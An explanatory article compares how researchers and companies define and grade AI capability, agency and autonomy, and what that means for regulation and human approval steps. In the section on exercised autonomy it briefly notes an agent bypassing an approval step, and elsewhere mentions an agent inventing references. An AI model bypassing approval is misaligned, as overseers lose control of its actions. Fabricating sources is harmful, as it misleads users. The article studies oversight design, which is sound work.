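# AI capability and autonomy: how they are related, and how their definitions guide regulation

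## What capability, autonomy and generality mean

Engineers, companies and regulators describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in terms of capability and autonomy. Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement. Either can change without the other, though people often speak of them as one thing.

A company might use a language model, a program that produces text, to answer customer complaints by email. In a chatbot, the model drafts a reply, and an employee copies the draft into an email program, edits it and sends it. The company could instead connect the same model to its mail server and have every draft wait until an employee clicks "approve". Or it could remove that step, so that replies go out without anyone reading them. The model and the quality of its writing are the same in all three cases, but a person does less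 of the work in each successive one.

Connecting the mail server let the software send email, which the chatbot had no way to do. Removing the click took a person out of the process without adding another action. Separate words for these two changes, and for the parts of the software where they happen, are useful.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window. Engineers call the software around a model its scaffold. The scaffold supplies the model's tools (functions it can call, such as a web search or a "send email" command), its memory, the loop that feeds the result of one step into the next, and any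 requests for approval. In the email example, the "approve" button is part of the scaffold, so a company can add or remove it without changing the model.

An AI agent can be defined as a system built on one or more models that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and point out that the leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes autonomy in its definition, reserving the term for AI that plans and acts "with little to no human oversight".

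This last wording is awkward because the email system with the "approve" button would arguably not be an agent, but the company could turn it into one by deleting the button. A definition based on tools avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and leaves its degree of autonomy to be determined afterwards.

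### Capability and generality

Capability is what a system can do when tested at its best, whatever its permissions in use. Testing it at its best matters because a poor set-up can hide what a model can do. In the experiments in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents had to work out how to select and prepare data. The same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid policies for handling the data with a strong one. A test result therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a tester who used only the weak scaffold would have rated the model too low.

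Generality is the breadth of different tasks a system can perform or learn. A system can be extremely capable without being general. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go but can do nothing else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, from a single game to the whole range of human cognitive work. The upper end of that range roughly corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists about twenty definitions of AGI.

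### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the range of actions a system can take, which depends largely on its tools and access. Connecting the mail server increased the email system's agency, while deleting the button increased its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for distinguishing the two because they can be adjusted separately. Someone worried about an agent can take tools away from it, or let it keep them but require it to ask before using them.

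Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", where the user may be a person or another AI agent. Suppose a second program, rather than an employee, clicks "approve" on each email. By this definition the email agent still has low autonomy, because it waits for its user. But if autonomy means operating without *human* involvement, the two programs together are highly autonomous. The second definition is the useful one for questions about human oversight.

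Papers use these terms differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for what an agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and "agency" for the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one component of agency, along with generality, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and "efficacy", its power to affect its surroundings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only part of agency that its experiments vary. A claim that a system has "more agency" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

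### Able, permitted, exercised

"Autonomy" can mean what a system is able to do alone, what someone lets it do alone, or what it does alone in practice.

*Autonomous capability* is the ability to complete a task without human help. In principle, a tester can measure it by assigning a task and not intervening. But people can also help in advance, by giving the agent a method. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* points out that an open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, whereas a detailed scaffold tests whether it can execute and adapt one it has been given. The agent may finish the task alone in both cases, but only success with the open instruction shows that it didn't need someone else's plan.

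*Permitted autonomy* is the independence that a designer, a deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) or the law allows. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare it to workplace authority, where an employee may be able to do a task but still need a signature first. All six authors work at ExxonMobil companies, and one of their examples is a system that looks after the firm's drilling data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it can locate the gaps, diagnose the cause and start the repair. The company still has a human supervisor approve consequential repairs, because a badly judged repair can corrupt downstream data. It could also restrict the system to recommendations and leave every repair to staff. The system's capability would be the same under either arrangement.

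*Exercised autonomy* is how independently a system acts in practice. Anthropic's researchers use "autonomy" in roughly this sense when they write that it is "not a fixed property of a model or system". They describe it as emerging in a particular deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user chooses to supervise. An agent with permission to send emails exercises less autonomy than it was granted if it stops to ask which of two refunds the company prefers. An agent that needs approval for each email can exercise more than it was granted. If an employee approves two hundred drafts without reading them, the system is in practice answering the mail by itself, even though the rules put a human in charge of every message. Feng and colleagues call such rubber-stamping an open problem for agents that seek only occasional approval. An agent might also bypass the approval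 step and so exercise autonomy that nobody granted.

Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy. In their approach, an organisation first assesses what the system can do, then chooses how much autonomy to permit, up to that level. This is sensible advice, but nothing physically stops a careless company from letting a poor agent run unsupervised, and a poor agent may do perfectly well on a simple enough task.

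The distinction between ability and permission is older than language models. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists as its first myth the belief that autonomy has only one dimension. The paper separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to handle a task by itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

### Four systems compared

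The entries in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| System | Capability | Agency | Exercised autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | One switch | High | One task |
| Protein-structure predictor | Very high in its field | Returns a prediction | Low | A family of molecular tasks |
| Calculator agent running in the background | Arithmetic | One tool | High | One kind of task |
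| Modern coding agent | High | Wide | Varies with its settings | Many tasks, mostly in software |

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, for years, with no one watching. If autonomy means operating without human involvement, a thermostat is clearly autonomous. The case is weaker under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's richer definition, which requires an agent to determine its own sequence of actions towards a goal, because a thermostat has no sequence to determine. Thermostats are also harmless in most homes, which is a reason not to treat autonomy by itself as a measure of danger.

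A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 works out the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules. Few systems are more capable in their own field. Yet in ordinary use it runs only when a scientist submits a molecule, and it takes no action on the result. It affects the world only through the people who read its predictions and decide what to make in the laboratory.

Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it cannot browse the web or write to a file, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums without supervision. The underlying model might be very strong, with abilities it cannot use without other tools. Feng and colleagues contrast this agent with one that has more agency but less autonomy because it has many tools and regularly asks its user for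 feedback.

A modern coding agent can read a project's files, change them and run the resulting program. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval without changing the model or its tools. This is the only one of the four systems whose place in the autonomy column depends on a setting its user can change in a few seconds.

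Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar result with different systems. They judge AlphaGo to be about as autonomous as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model that can do a far wider range of tasks. They rate Waymo's self-driving cars as more autonomous than either, although the cars can only drive. Others might rate these systems differently, but the ratings would have to change a lot for the more general systems to be the more autonomous ones.

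### Flexible but non-general systems

Many systems lie between single-purpose programs and AGI. A flexible but non-general system adapts to many tasks or settings within limits, but lacks human-level competence across cognitive work. For example, scientists have adapted protein-structure predictors to predict how proteins interact, find the sites where small molecules bind, and design small ring-shaped proteins called cyclic peptides. This sort of adaptation will not produce a model that can do unrelated work, such as negotiating a lease.

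Such systems are hard to sort into two categories. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. They classify models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose because these models are adaptable in this way, which puts them in the same group as chatbots that can discuss almost anything. Researchers also disagree about whether today's leading models are still in the middle ground or already beyond it.

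Systems in the middle ground matter because they can cause harm without being fully general. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that law should address a system's effects on society and its dangerous capabilities, and that either can arise before a system is fully general.

### The question for regulators

A regulator can act on capability alone if autonomy follows from it, because testing a model before release will also indicate how independently systems built on it will run. If people choose the level of autonomy separately, the regulator must also watch how they deploy those systems. A test of the email model's writing would give the same result for all three of the company's arrangements, including the one in which nobody reads the replies.

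*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule targets one thing as a stand-in for another and the two turn out not to match, or stop matching later. A regulator could make this mistake by using capability as a stand-in for autonomy. Capability is convenient because a laboratory can test it in advance, but whether it is a good stand-in depends on which sense of autonomy the regulator cares about. Tests can in principle reveal autonomous capability, since it is itself a kind of capability. Permitted autonomy, however, depends on settings, contracts and company policy, and exercised autonomy can be observed only once the system is in use.

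Feng and colleagues call autonomy a "deliberate design decision" that a developer can make separately from an agent's capability and the environment it works in. They also grant that capability and environment clearly influence autonomy. A developer may be free to supervise a very capable agent closely but still face pressure to give it more autonomy, from customers, competitors and the number of steps in a long task.

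## How researchers and engineers grade autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language-model agents existed. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater machines. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model with types of automation as well as levels. For example, a machine could do nearly all the information gathering but leave the decision to its operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces this history to the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation, which regulators and industry now rely on.

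The driving levels run from 0 to 5. A level 0 car has no automation, and a level 1 car has a single system that assists the driver. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 it handles all the driving under certain conditions, while the driver stands ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one.

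Each level combines what the car can do, where it can do it and what the driver still has to do. That works fairly well for driving, which is one task with one person at the wheel. Zheng and colleagues, the ExxonMobil team, object that scales borrowed from driving tend to merge technical capability and permission into a single ranking. For an office agent, what it can do and what it is allowed to do can easily differ, as in the email example.

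### Automated and autonomous

Military planners wanted to distinguish machines that follow instructions from machines that make choices, but they did not always draw the line in the same place. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) did not count systems with fixed rules as autonomous. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, quote the 2016 definition and call it paramount in defence and cybersecurity studies for the past ten years.

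Under the 2016 definition, a system whose rules permit no deviation is automated but not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A thermostat is therefore only automated, even if it runs unattended for years. A drone that plans a new route when its first is blocked is autonomous, at least in its navigation.

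Nearly every agent built on a language model passes this test. An agent asked to find a cheaper supplier will choose its own searches, drop the ones that fail and try others. The test separates such agents from thermostats, but it doesn't rank them or show how closely a person supervises them. A less often quoted part of the definition describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an "authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. The definition therefore requires both permission and ability, but it provides no way to grade either.

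### Independence from whom, and in what task

Autonomy means independence from someone. *Autonomy*, an explainer from the University of Queensland's law school, concludes that a system's technical features alone can never determine whether it is autonomous, because that depends on the role of the human.

Autonomy also depends on the task. A simple autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude, which gives the aircraft autonomy in flight. A better one plots a route around obstacles, which adds autonomy in navigation. Some can also land the aircraft, but people still refuel it. The whole aircraft never becomes autonomous at a definite point, although engineers could agree to call it autonomous once it taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself.

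The Queensland explainer judges the degree of autonomy in a task by how often a human has to step in and by what kind of instruction the system needs. By the second measure, an aircraft that accepts "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" is more autonomous than one that needs coordinates, altitudes and speeds. The two measures can conflict. Suppose one agent asks its user twenty yes-or-no questions in an hour, and another stops once so that the user can rewrite its entire plan. The first agent is less autonomous by the number of interventions but more autonomous by the kind of help it needs.

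Casanovas and Noriega also report a distinction that Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini drew in 2016 between "capacity independence", a system's ability to achieve a task on its own, and "organizational independence", which is being entrusted to do so. Much of the disagreement between the newer scales comes from which of these each scale grades.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. To show that this role can change while the technology stays the same, they describe one agent at five levels. The agent has a leading model that can operate a computer's graphical interface, along with tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and it shares a computer with its user. At each level, the user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

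At level 1 (L1), the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and offers code completions when the user starts plotting data. It takes only actions that the user has requested or approved.

At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. If the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for instance after noticing that it has started inventing references.

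At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent now plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which parts of the literature to examine more closely and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit its work directly or take control.

At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or approval for a consequential step. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas an L4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to approve or reject that choice.

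At L5 the user is an *observer*. The agent turns the original request into a finished report, with code and figures, and works around any obstacles. The user can read the agent's activity log but can control it only with an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues sketched the five versions as a thought experiment and did not build them. The example still illustrates their point, because the model at L5 is no more capable than the model at L1. A weak model could also operate at L5, but it would produce a worse report. Feng and colleagues expect the risks of L5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, and they don't present it as the goal. They see a better case for it in closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world.

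The levels combine how often the agent turns to the user with what the user can do without being asked, though a designer could separate the two. An agent might never ask for anything and still let its user interrupt and redirect it at any time. It would resemble L5 in how seldom it asks and L2 in how much control it leaves to the user.

### A profile instead of a ladder

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy as one of four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation. At A.3, a system can do most tasks independently but relies on its principal, the person or people it acts for, for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

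The other properties are efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from agents that pursue one goal directly (GC.1) to agents that can generate their own goals (GC.5). Generality runs from systems with a single speciality (G.1) to fully general systems (G.5).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, "mediated" (where the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent with limited power in a physical environment gets the same grade, E.3, as one with intermediate power in a mediated environment. An agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as critical infrastructure, gets E.5.

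Separate scores distinguish systems that would look alike on a single autonomy scale. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3 on autonomy, but AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1, because it can affect nothing except a game of Go, while Claude's is E.3. AlphaGo also scores two levels lower on both goal complexity (GC.2 against GC.4) and generality (G.1 against G.3). A Waymo self-driving car matches Claude on goal complexity and scores one level higher on autonomy and efficacy, but one level lower on generality.

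These differences affect what kind of oversight a system needs. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, greater autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and greater efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people wanted. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

A profile requires four judgements instead of one, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer no formula for combining them. They describe the efficacy grades as initial guidance that needs refinement. Software that acts on the world directly, such as an agent that transfers money or deletes a database, fits none of the three kinds of surroundings well, because it needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated category but note that it can also act more directly through its tools.

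### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng and colleagues grade what a system can do (Autonomous Capability Levels, C1 to C5) separately from what the company authorises it to do (Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5). Their A3 is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning, and returns a result when called | Performs one bounded task each time a person calls it | Hands on |
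| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people carry out every action | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision | Eyes on |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each action | Mind on |
| 5 | Monitors, adapts and runs whole operations over long periods | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Mind off |

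Reviewers start with the system's capability, which limits the level of permission it can have. A C3 system, for example, can have A3 at most. The reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether people could reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable at one level of permission, they consider a lower one. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system rather than deploy it.

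The framework has no risk test of its own. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires and decision process, and Zheng and colleagues tell other organisations to use their own or create them. Two companies could therefore agree on every definition in the table and still give the same system different permissions.

Reversibility matters most at A3, where an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. A coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled project would qualify because programmers can restore the earlier version. An agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process would need human approval or a way to limit the damage, because its actions can't be undone in the same way. At A4 nobody approves individual actions, so failures are more likely to come from a badly specified goal or limit. Zheng and colleagues expect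 most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

Zheng and colleagues' main case is the drilling-data system, in which a supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents. They rate each specialised agent only C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out. The system falls short of C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

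The cap would allow A4, but the company runs the system at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt downstream data, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. The team judged A3 safe enough because staff can check the results against reliable records, each specialised agent reasons for only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. They consider A2 workable too. Reversibility is a safeguard only if someone supervising the system notices the bad repairs.

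A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, but the company allows it only to advise (A2). There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and engineers cannot undo a sizing error once the equipment is down a well.

The cap is harder to defend for simple machines. A basic controller that only returns a result when called is rated C1, which limits it to A1, where a person must start every task. Yet thermostats run for years without a person starting each task, and Feng and colleagues argue that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that a less capable system may receive more freedom "within a tightly constrained scope", but their table does not allow for that exception.

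### One agent on three schemes

A university laboratory could give an AI purchasing agent the goal of keeping the lab stocked within a monthly budget. The agent could check the stockroom database, compare suppliers, place orders and follow up on late deliveries. The lab could use it in three ways: staff could ask it for a shopping list and place the orders themselves, have it prepare everything and approve each order before it goes out, or let it buy whatever it chooses within the budget. The grades below apply the published definitions, and some could reasonably be a level higher or lower.

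| What the scheme grades | Staff place the orders | Staff approve each order | Agent orders by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues: allowed autonomy | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | L1 (operator) | L4 (approver) | L4 or L5 (approver or observer) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.2 or A.4 | A.3 or A.4 | A.4 |
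| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: goal complexity | GC.3 | GC.3 | GC.3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: generality | G.2 | G.2 | G.2 |

The capability grade is C4 throughout, because the agent can do the same things whatever the lab permits. The allowed level rises by one each time the lab gives up some control.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent moves from L1 to L4 when it takes over the planning and leaves staff only the approvals. If the lab then removes the approvals, the level may not change, because an agent that consults staff only when it is stuck, for example when a supplier wants a new password, is still at L4. In ExxonMobil's framework, removing the approvals moves the agent from A3 to A4. A manager who assumed that "level 4" meant the same thing in both schemes could remove the approval step by mistake.

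Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale can be read two ways because its wording mixes ability with supervision. Each level describes what a system "can" do, which suggests A.4 in all three columns. But the descriptions also refer to reliance on the principal's input, and someone grading the supervision arrangement would assign A.2, A.3 and A.4 in turn. Lassiter and Bent classify this scale as centred on the agent's task performance, and Feng and colleagues' scale as centred on the user's role.

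There is no agreed way to convert between these scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, set its minimum autonomy for inclusion at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, which it equated with L2, the collaborator. But an A.3 system does most tasks itself and asks for input on critical decisions, which sounds at least as much like L3, the consultant.

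Grades based on design and grades based on permission are similar when software enforces the rules, but they can differ. For example, the purchasing agent's maker might design it to request approval only for orders above £500, while the university requires staff to read every order. The university has then permitted less autonomy than the maker designed. If the staff stop reading the small orders, the agent exercises more autonomy than the university permitted, and none of the three schemes has a grade for this situation.

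Scales that grade autonomy by ability can measure different abilities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate passes a chosen threshold. Adding an approval button would not change that level, though a stricter threshold could lower it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out six levels and requires an agent at L3 to be able to decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to agents that send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, and rates them only L2 because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. The same agents might rank much higher on a scale of user involvement, and this weakness would be a reason to worry about that higher rank.

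### Does one level hide too much?

If autonomy depends on the task, a single level for a whole system may mislead. In *ZGCM-1*, He, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe building a small language model with heavy use of AI agents. Nine of the main contributors then graded the agents' autonomy separately for 11 kinds of task. On their five-level scale, an L2 agent follows a procedure that people specify. An L3 agent adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. An L4 agent plans and carries out work within objectives that people set, and an L5 agent also chooses the objectives.

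The team settled on L4 for running experiments and for deployment, L2 for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms, and L3 for the other seven tasks. An average of about L3 would hide that people still directed the design work and that agents ran experiments without needing approval at each consequential step. He and colleagues conclude that autonomy is better described task by task.

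Commercial products vary in the same way. Staufer and colleagues found that one chat product could range from L1 in ordinary conversation to between L3 and L5 in its "deep research" mode. A customer designing an agent in HubSpot's Breeze, a business tool, works at L1 to L3, but the agent can then run at L5 when a change in the data triggers it. A range from L1 to L5 is accurate but covers the entire scale, so it is not very informative unless each level is listed with its task or mode.

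This objection is much stronger against giving each product a single grade than against grading itself. A company can grade the purchasing agent separately for comparing prices and for spending money. It then has to do more assessments and decide how finely to divide the work. That division affects the grades, as in ExxonMobil's data system, where the parts are C3 and the whole is C4.

### Would two reviewers agree?

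He and colleagues published all 99 individual ratings, and some differ widely. For acquiring data, six contributors chose L4, two chose L2 and one chose L1, even though they had worked on the same project and used the same written criteria. They agreed more closely on generating synthetic data, for which eight chose L3 and one chose L4.

The team's final grades did not always follow the majority either. Seven of the nine contributors put model evaluation at L4, but the team agreed on L3. Discussion may well have improved that judgement, but the final grade alone does not show that most raters had picked a higher one. The contributors were also grading their own workflow from experience, which may have differed from person to person, so outside reviewers given the same evidence might agree more closely.

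Other research suggests that agreement depends on what people have to judge. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) studied how much AI autonomy software developers would accept. Two researchers independently sorted the answers of 67 participants into levels, and their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how far current systems could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. Their agreement was only 0.539 and 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, even though the researchers had arranged extra reviews to limit the spread of ratings for each task.

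The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. A plausible reason is that the researchers in *You Shall Not Pass!* were classifying the same written answers, whereas the experts had to estimate what technology could do. If that is the reason, reviewers should find it easier to agree on permission, which a company can write down, than on capability. Staufer and colleagues found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries in their index, but this is weaker evidence because most entries did not concern autonomy and the second annotator was reviewing an existing answer rather than starting afresh.

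Agreement between reviewers matters a good deal for ExxonMobil's framework, because grading a system's capability one level too high also raises the cap on its permission. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave studying how those judgements vary to future work. A company could start studying this by having its engineers and its lawyers grade the same dozen systems before either group sees the other's grades.

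## Whether greater capability leads to greater autonomy

Someone who expects more capable AI to be more autonomous might believe any of three claims:

- Capability *entails* autonomy, so a capable enough system is autonomous whatever its makers intend.
- Capability makes autonomy *possible*, because a system can't do a job alone until it can do the job.
- Capability makes autonomy *likely*, because people give capable systems more freedom, or because the training that makes a system capable also makes it more independent.

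A single capable system that waits for approval before every action would refute the claim that greater capability entails greater autonomy. It would not refute the claim that greater capability makes greater autonomy more likely, because one company's caution does not show what other companies will do.

### Capability does not entail autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one research agent that have the same model and tools but different degrees of autonomy, which is evidence against the claim that greater capability entails greater autonomy. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy if its task is simple enough.

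This argument works for permitted autonomy, which people set, but not for autonomous capability, which is itself a kind of capability. Suppose a model that used to need human help after ten minutes of work can now go an hour without it. It has become more autonomous in the second sense, even if its owner never lets it run for more than five minutes. Much of the appeal of the claim that greater capability entails greater autonomy probably comes from confusing the two senses.

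Some definitions of AGI include autonomy, so any system that meets them must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most economically valuable work, so a highly capable system that always asked permission would not count. Eric Siegel, a machine-learning consultant, makes a similar argument in *The AI Paradox*, a column in Machine Learning Times. He writes that AGI would by definition mean supreme autonomy, since a machine that could do everything people do would need no human in the loop. But the law or a board of directors might require a human in the loop even if the machine didn't need one.

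Siegel's main argument is better evidence, and it counts against the claim that greater capability entails greater autonomy. Some of the most autonomous systems in business are fairly simple predictive models that decide whether to accept a card payment, which advertisement to show or which restaurant to inspect, without anyone reviewing each decision. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, can do far more, yet Siegel finds that companies generally need a person to check each output. Differences in the cost of mistakes explain what he calls a paradox. A badly chosen advertisement costs almost nothing, whereas bad strategic advice can cost a great deal. His generalisation is too strong for coding agents, whose users can turn approvals off. Even so, ranking a company's software by capability would give a quite different order from ranking it by autonomy.

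Evaluators often proceed as if greater capability entailed greater autonomy. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They consider these benchmarks insufficient and, following Feng and colleagues, want tests of how much user involvement an agent requests.

### What capability makes possible

In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hold that capability "unlocks" levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people use. They classify each system as narrow or general and rate its performance against people's. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an Exceptional system reaches the 99th, and a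 Superhuman system outperforms everyone. They use "AGI" for general systems at almost any level of performance, so the ChatGPT of 2023 counts as Emerging AGI.

They then match these ratings to levels of autonomy. Level 0, which the table leaves out, is work without AI.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI |
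| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate as equals | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | No entry | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

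A general system can often unlock a level of autonomy at a lower capability rating than a narrow system needs, because its skills are uneven. Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, so people can give it more autonomy on those tasks.

People may choose a lower level of autonomy than a system could handle. Morris and colleagues give the example of a car that never needs a driver, but whose owner might turn the automation off to teach a learner, take a driving test, enjoy the drive or cope with a broken sensor.

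The table lists no narrow system at level 5, the highest level of autonomy, even though the narrow systems that approve card payments act with no one watching. Morris and colleagues leave them out because they expect a fully autonomous AI to act as people intend without continuous oversight and to know when to consult someone. They also define "unlocking" as the point at which people could successfully deploy and adopt a way of working. The table is therefore a forecast of when each kind of autonomy will work well, and a company can grant autonomy long before then.

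Some people have already given AI systems more autonomy than the systems' abilities support. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, worked alone but could not reliably recognize their own limits, an ability that Morris and colleagues say autonomy levels 3 to 5 may need. A model could become much better at chemistry or programming without getting any better at stopping to ask when it should, so higher general test scores may not make it suited to more autonomy.

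*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes capability and autonomy as influencing each other. A system that understands and manipulates its environment better can operate more autonomously, and greater autonomy often leads developers to improve those abilities.

### When a capability gain matters: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses an agent to reconcile its accounts, and each job takes 80 steps. The agent's autonomous capability is the number of steps it can complete correctly before it needs help. Its permitted autonomy is the number of steps the company lets it take before it must stop for approval. If the company's limits hold, then

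exercised autonomy ≤ the lower of autonomous capability and permitted autonomy.

The agent might also stop sooner, for instance to ask a question. The company keeps its limit at 10 steps and upgrades the model three times.

| Upgrade | Steps the agent can do alone | Steps allowed | Most steps it takes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, rising to 8 | 10 | 4, rising to 8 |
| Second | 8, rising to 20 | 10 | 8, rising to 10 |
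| Third | 20, rising to 80 | 10 | 10, unchanged |

The first upgrade immediately raises exercised autonomy without anyone deciding that it should, because the company had already permitted 10 steps and the old model couldn't get that far. The second upgrade raises it further, until the agent reaches the limit. The third upgrade is the largest improvement, but it has no immediate effect on exercised autonomy because the agent is already at the limit.

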